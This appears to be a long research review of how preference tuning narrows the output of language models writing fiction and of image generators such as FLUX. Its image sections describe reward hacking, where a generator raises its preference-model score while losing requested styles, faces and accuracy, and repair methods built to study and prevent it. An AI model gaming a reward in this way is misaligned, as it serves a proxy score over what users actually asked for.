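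Literary fiction lost the most emotion. The share of high-intensity sentences was 20 percentage points lower in the final model's continuations than in the original *New Yorker* endings, compared with 7 points lower for the workshop stories and 6 for StoryStar. The final model's style also remained far from that of *The New Yorker* but came close to that of the other two sources. Stories from those two sources were already less intense and closer to the model's usual style, so the smaller differences don't mean that it wrote popular fiction better. Topic jumps evened out about as much for StoryStar as for *The New Yorker*, so literary fiction did not lose the most on every measure.

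The three sources also became hard to tell apart. On the team's measure of style distance, the largest difference between two sources fell from 0.61 in the human endings to 0.01 in the final model's continuations, even though the model had at least 40 percent of each story and an instruction to maintain its tone, style and voice. This suggests that the model lost breadth across sources as well as diversity within each prompt.

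One could object that good editors also cut excess emotion and smooth out erratic prose. Li and colleagues reply that the *New Yorker* stories were professionally edited, and the tuned model moved away from their style. This is a good reply, but they didn't ask readers to compare the continuations, so we don't know whether readers find the flatter ones worse.

### How much of the loss comes from preference tuning

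The base model received only the opening of the story, while the later versions also received an instruction to continue it in the same style. To separate the effect of this difference in prompts from that of instruction training, Li and colleagues gave the base model a similar instruction in plain text and recalculated the results on matched stories.

The prompt reduced style variance more than the training did. On *New Yorker* stories, the instruction alone cut the base model's style variance from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70. Instruction training lowered it to 0.52, and DPO lowered it by the same amount again, to 0.34. The prompt therefore accounted for about 93 percent of the apparent loss between the base model and the instruction-trained model. It had no such effect on topic jumps. Their unevenness was 0.100 for the base model with the instruction, 0.086 after instruction training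 and 0.079 after DPO, so instruction training caused about two-thirds of the decline.

The fairest test of DPO compares the model just before and just after it, since both versions received the same prompt. The style variance among five continuations of the same opening fell by more than half after DPO. DPO also removed most of the remaining differences between the sources, so the model largely stopped adapting to the kind of story it was continuing. The share of high-intensity sentences differed between the most and least intense sources by 17.8 points in the human endings, 12.3 points after instruction training and 3.6 points after DPO. For unevenness, the gap between sources was 0.012 in the human endings, 0.015 after instruction training and 0.004 after DPO.

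*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the preference data for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, a smaller model in the same family. Much of that data comes from Delta Learning, a method that pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, and GPT models judged some of the other pairs. If the larger model's data is similar, its DPO stage mostly taught it to write like other language models, so the taste of a human majority is a poor explanation for the change.

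OLMo may also be an extreme case. Li and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three other models, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Tuning reduced high-intensity emotion for every model on every source. But on *New Yorker* stories, all three tuned models ended within about two points of the human level, while OLMo ended at half that level. Llama's style variance rose on the workshop and StoryStar stories. For these models, tuning mostly corrected an excess of emotion. The comparisons cover only the base and instruction-tuned versions, so they can't show what preference tuning contributed.

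### The same stages with different data

Karouzos and colleagues found that the effect of DPO depends heavily on the training that comes before it. They followed two versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 through instruction training, DPO and reinforcement learning. The Think version learned from step-by-step reasoning by two other models, while the Instruct version learned from a broader mix of sources. The team sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. Averaged over 15 tasks, the changes were, in percentage points of the base model's diversity:

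| Version | Instruction training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think version therefore lost 4 points during DPO and the other version lost 23, although their total losses were about the same. This is probably because instruction training had left the Think version with little diversity to lose. Instruction training also reduced diversity more than DPO did for the poems in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

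Developers started the Instruct version from the Think version after Think's instruction training, so the two are not independent. Instruct's broader data recovered a median of 40 percent of the diversity that Think had lost, so training by imitation can restore diversity as well as remove it.

On story prompts, the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for both tuned versions. A language-model judge still preferred the tuned versions' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. Models that received reinforcement learning without the two earlier stages kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but their stories won only about half of their comparisons. Users may therefore be happy with the less varied model, since each of them sees a better story. The Think version's stories also used more varied wording than the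 base model's, but their meanings were more alike, so someone counting different words could have concluded that diversity had increased.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures repetition by dividing how often two of a model's answers match by how often two people's answers match, so a ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself too much. On opinion surveys, three of the four models tested began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and all four came close to 1 when fine-tuned on enough human answers. On programming problems, ratios that began between 0.74 and 1.64 also moved toward 1.

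OLMo's instruction training also brought a base model whose writing was too varied closer to human writing. But the training examples were not a sample of literary fiction, so there was no guarantee that the model's variety would end up matching that of *The New Yorker*. Training a model to match human answers on one task can also harm its other abilities. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to match the spread of answers on the game show *Family Feud* and found that it lost creative ability.

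### Why so many stories have lighthouses

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) searched the training data for the source of repetition. They asked each of four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, for 5,000 stories, using prompts such as "Write a story". Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3 percent contained at least one of 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2 percent, "keeper" in 48.1 percent and the name "Elias" in 26.5 percent.

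These words are rare in human fiction. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, 52.7 times per million in the stories used to train OLMo 3 after its base stage, and only 2.7 times per million in a collection of contemporary novels. At least one of the 11 words appeared in 3.0 percent of the stories in the instruction data, 8.0 percent of those in the DPO data and 10.9 percent of those in the reinforcement learning data.

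The preference data is therefore a plausible source, but frequency alone can't explain how such a small share came to dominate the output. Preference tuning could have amplified that share. By the formula in the previous section with β = 0.1, ideal tuning would raise these stories from 3 to 88 percent of the output if they won about 63 percent of their comparisons with other stories.

No one has shown that such stories do win so often. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen story in each DPO pair, but DPO trains on the difference between the chosen and rejected stories. If lighthouses were just as common in the rejected stories, training on the pairs would not make the model favor them. Comparing the two sets would be an easy next test. Many of the training stories also contain copyrighted characters or adult content, and Hamilton and Mimno suggest, without having tested it, that models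 trained to avoid both may end up writing harmless tales about clockmakers and lighthouse keepers.

### When users ask for something else

A narrow default would matter less if users could easily override it, but Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) show in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that tuning can make this harder. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions to train GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favor one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. At intervals during training, they asked the models new questions using two prompts. One named no perspective, and the other described a perspective and told the model to answer from it.

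The trained side soon dominated the neutral answers. With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. This decline happened with instruction training, DPO and RLHF, and was greater in the DPO and RLHF runs with a weaker KL penalty. It came later when the models answered in their own words, and some models that no longer chose the opposing answer could still argue for it.

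A model might fail because it ignores the request or because it can no longer identify what the request calls for. Dierking and colleagues tested this by asking models which of two answers expressed a given perspective. When a model failed to follow a perspective, it usually also failed to recognize the matching answer. Further training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the model's default. A developer could therefore keep a default that most users like and still repair the model's response to other requests.

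The training in this experiment was deliberately one-sided, and the questions were about values, not fiction. Still, the results suggest one reason OLMo might have failed to keep the voice of a *New Yorker* story when told to. Researchers could test this by asking each version to pick the ending that matches a given voice. If the tuned model can still recognize the voice, the problem lies in how it writes.

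### Giving unusual stories more weight

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) tried to repair preference tuning itself. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, they changed DPO so that the model learns more from unusual stories that readers liked. They multiply the ordinary DPO loss for each pair by a weight δ, which measures how different the chosen story is from the other stories for the same prompt. They scale δ so that the most typical story for a prompt gets zero weight and the average weight is one. Only the chosen story's difference counts, so an unusual story that readers disliked gets no extra weight.

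Chung and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on stories from a Reddit writing forum, using upvotes to decide which of two stories was better. Given a prompt that began "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now," GPT-4o kept writing about nervous new rulers. The trained Llama model wrote about a president, a bear prince, a couple sheltering from a storm, and a family that hunts sea spirits.

In blind comparisons of four stories from each model, judges always found the new model's set more diverse than GPT-4o's, and 68 percent of the time they thought it contained the best story. The new model's set was more diverse than that of a model trained with ordinary DPO in 62 percent of comparisons and less diverse in 26 percent, with no significant difference in quality. The judges were five of the paper's authors, and they read summaries of the stories, so these results don't cover prose style.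 The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reported a 23 percent gain in diversity for a 5 percent drop in the automatic quality score.

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) later got much worse results when they used this method to train the same base model on their own selection of stories. The model's stories were diverse, but only 1.7 percent met the test for completeness, and human judges gave the stories an average of 1.79 out of 5 for quality. Chung and colleagues had already seen quality drop when each prompt had only four stories. They had fixed this by setting a minimum weight or using better stories, which somewhat reduced diversity. The method may therefore need more careful data selection than the first results suggested.

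Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, instead choose pairs in which the winner is good and rare and the loser is poor and common. Their best version used 35.1 percent more unique words than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its output was of higher quality. But more varied words can come with less varied stories, as they did in the Think version of OLMo. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* also reports that emotional arcs and types of opening still become more alike in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity.

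DivLM, a system built by Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, got the best results in their own comparison. They first trained the base model on books, then added back 60 percent of the weight changes that instruction training had made. Adding back all of the changes made the model more reliable but left too little variety to build on. They then used reinforcement learning to reward groups of ten stories for covering different genres, tones, styles and names, provided each story met a minimum quality standard. Human judges rated DivLM's stories 4.02 out of 5 for quality and 3.87 for diversity, while stories from Chung and colleagues' method scored 2.95 for diversity. On a measure based on meaning, DivLM's stories had 76 percent of the variety of human stories for the same prompts, compared with 42 percent for the ordinary instruction-tuned model.

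DivLM no longer learns from people's choices between stories, so it is more a replacement for preference tuning than a fix. The researchers instead chose the categories that should vary: nine genres, three tones (humorous, somber and neutral) and three styles (descriptive, action-focused and dialogue-heavy). The genres came from an analysis of Goodreads, a website where readers catalog and review books. The reward is higher when stories are spread more evenly across these categories, which can help a genre that most raters would pass over. It does not directly help storytelling traditions that differ in other ways, such as how they order events or address their audience.

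## An image generator trained to score well with a preference model

Preference tuning can narrow a generator's output even when the prompt names the style the user wants. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes training the image generator FLUX.1 Dev to score well with a model of human preferences. In the worst case, the generator lost three-quarters of its coverage of art styles on prompts that asked for those styles by name. Chen and colleagues call this preference mode collapse, in which the generator converges on a narrow kind of high-scoring image. They treat it as reward hacking, where a generator raises its score without giving people more of what they want.

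The preference model was HPS-v2.1, a version of CLIP trained further on people's choices between images to predict their preferences. CLIP is a network that turns images and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar ones. HPS-v2.1 scores a picture by the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and the prompt's, which is high when the two point in nearly the same direction.

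Chen and colleagues compared three existing training methods. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO generate a group of images for each prompt, score them, and make the above-average ones more likely. SRPO uses the reward model's gradient, which shows how to change an image to raise its score. They trained the first two for 300 steps and SRPO for 20, the length its developers recommend.

### What DivGenBench measures

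To measure the collapse, the team built DivGenBench, a benchmark of 3,200 prompts. It has 800 prompts for each of four properties:

| Property | What the prompts request | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Combinations of age, ethnicity, gender and 40 physical features | Average similarity between pairs of faces, according to a face-recognition model |
| Style | 27 art styles from WikiArt, an online art collection | Artistic style coverage |
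| Layout | Two to five objects of one of 80 kinds | How little the objects' positions overlap between images |
| Tone | 18 terms for brightness, contrast and saturation | Photographic variance, the summed spread of those three quantities |

To measure style coverage, a program finds the WikiArt painting closest in style to each generated image. It counts how many different paintings are matched and estimates what share of the collection would be matched with unlimited images. It then divides this share by the share for a separate set of real paintings. The original FLUX scored 0.179, so it covered about 18 percent as much of the collection as the real paintings did.

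Three of these four measures compare images made for different prompts, so they mainly capture breadth. The fourth, layout, compares images made from the same prompt, so it captures some within-prompt diversity. None of the four measures whether an image matches its prompt. If a generator painted a Cubist picture for every Rococo prompt and vice versa, its style coverage could stay the same.

### Higher scores and fewer styles

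These are the results of training on HPS-v2.1 alone. GenEval is a separate benchmark that tests whether images contain the objects a prompt describes.

| | Original FLUX | Flow-GRPO | DanceGRPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 score | 0.310 | 0.367 | 0.361 | 0.296 |
| Style coverage | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.130 | 0.234 |
| Photographic variance | 0.408 | 0.168 | 0.259 | 0.352 |
| Face similarity (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.348 | 0.259 |
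| Layout variation | 0.563 | 0.389 | 0.488 | 0.580 |
| GenEval accuracy | 0.663 | 0.517 | 0.522 | 0.623 |

Flow-GRPO raised the HPS score the most and lost the most variety on every measure. In the team's sample images, both Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO gave people nearly identical faces even when the prompts described them differently, and ignored requests for low-key lighting or black and white. The damage went beyond unusual styles, since GenEval accuracy also fell and the tuned models got simple requests wrong, such as the number of sandwiches on a table.

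Flow-GRPO's images did not score much better on other automatic measures. Their score from the reward model ImageReward rose slightly, from 1.670 to 1.703, their PickScore barely changed, and their score from a model of aesthetic ratings fell from 6.417 to 5.888.

Chen and colleagues designed the diversity measures themselves, so their test with human judges is important. Twenty people compared images from five models and chose the model whose images best reflected the requested diversity without repetition. For tone, they chose original FLUX 26.7 percent of the time and Flow-GRPO 7.7 percent. For style, the shares were 18.2 and 8.6 percent.

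The training method matters, since DanceGRPO reached almost the same HPS score as Flow-GRPO and kept three times as much style coverage. SRPO gained style coverage, but its HPS score ended below the original model's, so it didn't show that a generator can get a higher HPS score and keep its range. Flow-GRPO might have done better with different settings, because the team took its configuration from training on PickScore. They object that Flow-GRPO's KL penalty needs a lot of manual tuning.

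Adding a second reward for how well the image matches the text, measured with CLIP, raised Flow-GRPO's style coverage from 0.044 to 0.133. Its GenEval accuracy with both rewards was 0.636. But adding the second reward slightly lowered DanceGRPO's style coverage, to 0.108.

Other researchers have seen similar biases in HPS. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training on HPS produced over-saturated pictures and made the generator worse at composing the requested scene. *E-GRPO* (2026) also found over-saturation when HPS was the only reward. Adding a CLIP reward reduced the problem, but human faces still sometimes appeared in pictures that should have had none, such as a jellyfish asleep in a space station.

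### Correcting the reward with D²-Align

Chen and colleagues think the collapse comes mainly from the reward model's biases. In one of their examples, a prompt asked for minimalism and the generator produced an oily, overworked picture. A person gave it a low score, but HPS gave it a high one. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt before scoring the picture brought the HPS score down. (Reward models also have trouble with images that are meant to be ugly or strange.)

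Their method, D²-Align, replaces hand-picked words with a vector b that it learns and adds to the prompt's embedding e. It first computes two shifted versions of the embedding:

e₊ = normalize(e + b)

e₋ = normalize(e − b)

Here "normalize" rescales an embedding to length one. D²-Align then combines the two versions:

ẽ = e₋ + ω(e₊ − e₋)

The corrected reward is the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and ẽ. The team set ω to 1.5, so ẽ equals 1.5e₊ − 0.5e₋, which lies beyond e₊ in the direction away from e₋.

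Training has two stages. In the first, the generator is frozen and produces images from a set of prompts, while b is trained for 3,000 steps to maximize the corrected reward for these images. In the second, b is frozen and the generator is trained on the corrected reward for 20 steps. The reward model's weights never change.

It is not obvious why the first stage should remove a bias, since it uses no human judgments about gloss or overworked detail and nothing in it identifies which images HPS overrates. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes D²-Align as removing a bias direction from the embedding space, but the formula adds a vector. If b is small, ẽ is roughly e + 2b, so every prompt gets about the same addition. Because b is fitted to the original generator's images, it probably points toward something those images have in common. The corrected reward may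 therefore work partly like a KL penalty, by favoring images that resemble the original model's. But this can't be the whole explanation, because D²-Align ended with more style coverage than the original model.

The team also put the learned vector into DanceGRPO's reward and left the rest of its training unchanged:

| | Original FLUX | DanceGRPO | DanceGRPO with the vector | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
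| HPS-v2.1 score | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.319 | 0.343 |
| Style coverage | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.205 | 0.253 |
| Photographic variance | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.437 | 0.412 |
| Face similarity (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.278 | 0.251 |
| Layout variation | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.604 | 0.636 |
| GenEval accuracy | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.641 | 0.636 |

The DanceGRPO comparison is the best evidence that the reward caused much of the damage, because only the reward changed. All four diversity measures recovered to at least the original level. But the gain in HPS score also shrank from 0.051 to 0.009, so some of the recovery may have occurred because training changed the generator less.

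D²-Align kept more of the HPS gain. Flow-GRPO with the added CLIP reward matched D²-Align's HPS score (0.343) and GenEval accuracy, but its style coverage was only 0.133, compared with 0.253 for D²-Align. In a blind test on 100 ordinary prompts, 20 people picked the best of five images and chose D²-Align's 48.2 percent of the time. People also chose it most often when judging requested diversity, with 37.3 percent of the choices for style.

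D²-Align uses the same arithmetic as feature steering, but it steers the reward model during training, and the generator's weights still change. No one has matched the vector b to a recognizable property, so it isn't an interpretable feature, and users can't adjust it like a slider. D²-Align therefore leaves decisions about taste with the people whose choices trained HPS and the developers who correct it.

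All these experiments used one generator, and the same team designed both the repair and the benchmark. The 27 art styles are almost all Western, with the Japanese woodblock style ukiyo-e as the main exception, so the results are weak evidence about Madhubani painting or Orthodox icons. The original FLUX may also be a poor standard for how much variety a generator should have. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu et al., 2026) lists its earlier post-training as unknown, so its developers may have already narrowed its range by tuning it on preferences.

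### Would an unbiased reward be enough?

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that imperfect rewards are only part of the problem. Even with an accurate reward model, if a single image has the highest reward, the best generator puts all its probability on that image as the KL weight β approaches zero. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise describes mode collapse as a structural tendency of maximizing reward alone.

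This argument is about within-prompt diversity, while Chen and colleagues mostly measured breadth. With a fair reward model, a generator that always produced the best-scoring image would give the same Rococo painting for every Rococo prompt, but it could still paint a Cubist picture on request. It would lose breadth only if the reward favored the same look for different requests, or if training damaged its ability to follow requests. So a better reward could plausibly prevent the loss Chen and colleagues found, but it wouldn't by itself make a generator produce varied pictures of "a garden".

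Tan and colleagues confirmed the loss of within-prompt diversity in the same generator with a different reward. They trained FLUX.1 Dev on PickScore with Flow-GRPO and made 100 images for each of 85 prompts. The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains, fell from 5.1 to 2.8. With a KL penalty, it fell only to 3.6, but PickScore improved less than half as much. In the original Flow-GRPO experiments, on another generator, the penalty had preserved diversity with very little loss of reward.

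### Rewarding variety within a prompt

Several fixes from late 2025 and 2026 reward variety directly. Language-model researchers often do this by rewarding high entropy, but Tan and colleagues show that the usual measure of entropy can't detect the collapse in a flow-matching model. It depends only on the amount of random noise in each denoising step, which a preset schedule determines, so training can change which images the model produces without changing that entropy. Tan and colleagues instead measure variation with an image-recognition network and add it to the reward.

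The strength of this addition determines the trade-off between variety and PickScore. One setting gave a Vendi score of 6.4, above the original model's 5.1, and a PickScore of 0.235, between the original's 0.226 and plain Flow-GRPO's 0.243. The setting with the highest PickScore, 0.246, had a Vendi score of only 3.6. The addition can therefore beat plain Flow-GRPO on both measures, but developers who want the highest PickScore still lose some variety.

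*DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the images for each prompt into groups that look alike and gives a larger bonus to images in small groups. The bonus is proportional to √(N/n), where N is the number of images for the prompt and n is the size of the group. With 24 images, an image in a group of 6 gets a factor of 2, and one in a group of 18 gets about 1.15. The method also restrains training most in the early denoising steps, because the first third of the steps accounts for about two-thirds of the change in diversity. At the same image quality, it improved diversity by 13 to 18 percent.

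DRIFT, the method in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, trains on groups of similar images with less extreme differences in reward, adds noise to the prompts' embeddings, and rewards variety within each group. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore, ordinary training reduced variety, measured by Vendi score, from 72.7 to 36.2. DRIFT got a higher reward than ordinary training but raised the Vendi score only to 44.0.

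Neither the DRIFT paper nor Tan and colleagues included D²-Align in their comparisons, so there is no good basis for ranking the repairs. They also address different problems. A bonus for variety doesn't ensure that images match the requested style, so someone who asked for an ink-wash scroll could get ten different photographs.

### Checking for the requested style

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, found that a newer generator also lost requested styles. They trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter model, using a reward model based on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare images from unnamed models. Training on this reward alone hardly helped, as an AI judge preferred the trained model to the original in only 51 percent of comparisons. For another generator, Ideogram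 4, the figure was 27 percent.

The team then added checks in which another model answers yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether it has the requested objects and style. FLUX.2-dev's win rate rose to 64 percent, but an examination of 205 of its failures found that the generator repeatedly replaced requested styles with cinematic photorealism. When a prompt asked for the style of Elsa Beskow, a Swedish children's book illustrator, the original model kept the storybook look, while the tuned one moved toward a photograph. Rewarding the generator for following the prompt, including its style, was therefore not enough to cancel the bias toward photographs.

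To fix this, the team added a veto for prompts that ask for a non-photographic style. A model compares the new image with one that the original generator made from the same prompt, and if the new image has drifted toward photorealism, it loses any positive preference reward. Images that pass get no bonus, which reduces the incentive to exploit the check. Rewarding images for passing produced a win rate of only 53 percent, compared with 63 percent for the veto.

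Their best version averaged the weight changes from a model trained with the veto and one trained without it. In live votes on Arena, it rated 69 points higher than the original, which corresponds to winning about 60 percent of direct comparisons. The team did not measure style coverage, so it isn't clear how much breadth the veto restored. The veto also works only against problems that someone has already noticed. The training prompts left out non-English requests and requests centered on niche named entities, so the checks may do little for traditions that users mostly request in those ways.

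## Requests for ugly, sad or strange images

Some users want pictures that most raters would mark down, such as an ugly face for satire or a poster about grief with gloom and clashing colors. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, tested whether image generators follow such requests and whether reward models score the fitting picture higher. One generator tuned on a general preference score usually failed to move toward the requested look. HPSv3, the 2025 successor to the reward model in the previous section, more often gave the higher score to the picture that didn't fit the request.

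The majority effect can't explain this by itself, because it applies mainly to open prompts, and these prompts specify what the user wants.

### Prompts that ask for a bad picture

Guo and colleagues had the vision-language model Qwen3-VL rewrite 300 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned images, to ask for properties that people usually dislike. These properties came from the guidelines for VisionReward, a dataset in which people rate images separately on qualities such as lighting, color and detail. The guidelines describe what deserves a bad rating on each quality, and the team turned two to four of these descriptions into requests. One prompt asked for a dimly lit street with a barely visible red double-decker bus, "evoking loneliness and anxiety". Each generator made one image from each original caption and one from its rewritten version.

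Qwen3-VL then judged which of the two images fit the rewritten prompt better, and the team treated its choice as the correct answer. Its ratings agreed with those of human judges at a kappa of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). This agreement is high enough to detect large differences, but not to rank models a few points apart. The same model wrote the prompts and judged the images, which is a weakness. GPT-5-Chat, from a different developer, chose the same image in 85 percent of pairs, even though the team counted its ties as votes for the ordinary picture.

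### What the reward models chose

Each reward model scored both images against the rewritten prompt. Accuracy is how often the better-fitting image got the higher score. AUROC measures how well the scores separate pairs where the unusual image fit better from pairs where the ordinary one did. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Model | Whose choices it learned from | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
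| BLIP-L | None | 97% | 0.89 |
| CLIP-L | None | 91% | 0.81 |
| PickScore | Users | 85% | 0.71 |
| HPS (first version) | Users | 84% | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | Recruited raters | 76% | 0.71 |
| MPS | Recruited raters | 71% | 0.58 |
| HPSv2.1 | Recruited raters | 57% | 0.53 |
| HPSv3 | Mostly recruited raters | 38% | 0.39 |

HPSv3 did worse than chance at picking the image that matched the prompt. Given a prompt for a blurry, distorted picture of a building in poor lighting, it scored the clean picture 11.56 and the blurry one 0.17. It did no better with emotions, picking the happy image 81 percent of the time when the prompt was for anger.

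CLIP-L and BLIP-L, which match images with captions and have had no preference training, did best, so the prompts were not too complicated for small networks. HPSv2.1, PickScore, MPS and ImageReward all started from networks of this kind, so preference training probably weakened their ability to match images with these prompts.

The accuracy figures overstate how good the best models are. Judging from the team's other published scores, the unusual image was the right answer in about nine pairs out of ten, so a program that always chose it would be about 90 percent accurate. This shortcut doesn't improve AUROC, and CLIP-L and BLIP-L still score highest on that measure.

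### Scores for real paintings

Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 real artworks in many styles. The artworks averaged 5.86 on HPSv3. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23 and a flower study by Renoir got 8.44, while polished AI images typically get 10 to 15. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) reports benchmark averages of 10.43 for Flux Dev, 8.19 for Hunyuan and 5.31 for Stable Diffusion 3. The artworks' average would rank between Hunyuan and Stable Diffusion 3, although the benchmark used different prompts.

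HPSv3 was trained mostly on AI images and photographs, which may be why it scores paintings badly. Training a generator compares images made for the same prompt, so a low average for all paintings would do little harm as long as a good Expressionist painting outscored a glossy photograph when the prompt asked for Expressionism. Guo and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that consistently low scores discourage generators from producing these styles whatever the cause. The test with pairs of images is better evidence because it addresses that comparison directly.

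The developers' choices contributed to the shortage of paintings. Ma and colleagues collected about 5 million real images, most of them photographs, and needed a model to pick the best ones. The available model strongly favored oil paintings. They thought this preference might not reflect human taste, so they trained a replacement. The selected images were meant to mark the top of the quality scale, so the top of the scale probably looks much more like photography than painting.

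Taste also changes, and a reward model records it at one moment. *The Scream* dates from a period when critics rejected much of what museums now prize. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* argues that a reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have scored Manet's *Olympia* below the average academic painting. It would presumably have given low scores to many deservedly forgotten paintings too, so a low score is not evidence of merit. But training a generator only to raise its score would have favored neither kind.

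### What the generators produced

HPSv3 gives low scores to blur and gloom, so Guo and colleagues could use it to detect them. They scored a generator's ordinary and unusual images against the original caption and measured how much lower the unusual one scored. A large drop means the generator moved well away from the conventional look. They also trained a smaller Qwen model on VisionReward to rate the requested properties without seeing the prompt.

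| Generator | Main target of the extra tuning | HPSv3 score of unusual image | Fall in HPSv3 | Fall in property ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | – | 9.1 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores | 12.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 10.2 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Flux Krea | One team's taste | 7.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | – | 6.5 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
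| The same, tuned on PickScore | PickScore | 10.7 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Nano Banana | Not public | 2.7 | 9.4 | 3.3 |

DanceFlux is a version of Flux Dev that ByteDance tuned with DanceGRPO, one of the training methods in the previous section. In about 64 percent of cases, its image from the rewritten prompt fit that prompt no better than its image from the ordinary caption. In a separate test of emotions, its angry faces scored 0.27, compared with 0.51 for Flux Dev. One of its two rewards was a CLIP score, which should favor images that fit the prompt, but this wasn't enough to offset the effect of the other reward, HPSv2.1.

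Tuning on PickScore did less damage. It made Stable Diffusion 3.5's unusual images more polished, but did not significantly reduce how often they fit the rewritten prompt better than the ordinary images did. The images therefore still changed in the requested direction about as often, but not by as much. This matches the reward model results, where PickScore was much more accurate than HPSv2.1.

Guo and colleagues think Flux Dev's developers had probably already tuned it for aesthetics. If so, comparing it with DanceFlux understates the total effect of aesthetic tuning.

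### Whose choices trained the scores

Guo and colleagues trace the bias to the people and procedures behind reward models, with HPSv3 as their main example. Ma and colleagues report that 89 percent of the HPSv3 raters were between 18 and 40, and they consider it an advantage that this group captures the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers". The rater profile they published covers gender, age and occupation, but not nationality or cultural background.

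The team screened raters before they judged any training images. Twenty professional artists labeled 600 pairs of images, and prospective raters had to match these labels on at least 16 of 20 randomly chosen pairs. This screens out careless people, but also people whose taste differs from the artists'. Between 9 and 19 raters then judged each training pair, and the team kept only pairs where confidence in the choice was at least 95 percent. A minority taste would show up in pairs that split raters 60 to 40, so this filter removes much of the minority's influence before training begins.

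Ma and colleagues see this as quality control and present the rise in average agreement, from 59.9 percent in the previous dataset to 76.5 percent in theirs, as an improvement. HPSv3 estimates how uncertain each of its scores is, but its developers added this to deal with unreliable labels, and users can't learn from it which people would prefer which picture. The strict filter produced only about 650,000 of the 1.5 million training pairs. The rest came from older datasets and from choices by users of the image generator Midjourney.

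Age is probably a minor cause, since nothing suggests that people over 40 like blurry pictures more. The instructions given to raters seem more important. Ma and colleagues told raters to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics as well as how closely an image matched the text. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that raters for HPSv2 gave image quality priority over fit with the text. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) describes these raters as average annotators without special training in art. Ordinary prompts rarely ask for an ugly picture, so a reward model trained on these ratings can learn that sharp, bright images are always better.

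Another possible cause is that most raters judge pictures that someone else asked for. PickScore and the first HPS were trained on choices made by users of image generators, and they were the two most accurate preference models in Guo and colleagues' test. A user who types "gloomy" presumably wants a gloomy picture, while a recruited rater may pick the nicer one. This is only a hypothesis, because the six models differ in many other ways. A developer could test it by collecting choices from both users and recruited raters for the same prompts.

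### Attractive faces

Raters can favor attractive faces even when asked to judge image quality. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, recruited people to rank sets of four faces and analyzed the answers of 47 of them. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Comparing only the real photographs, which rules out differences in how well a generator had drawn the faces, they found that participants tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher, even when told to judge image quality. The effect was larger when participants were told to rank by aesthetic preference.

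To look for the same bias in reward models, Mannering and colleagues took 100 face images and edited 40 attributes one at a time, including age, hair color and attractiveness. For PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score, between 0.49 and 0.68. For ImageReward, it ranked fourth, at 0.30. ImageReward's raters were told to judge fit with the text, fidelity and harmlessness, which may be why its bias is weaker. PickScore was trained on users' own choices and still had a correlation of 0.64, so that kind of training doesn't prevent the bias.

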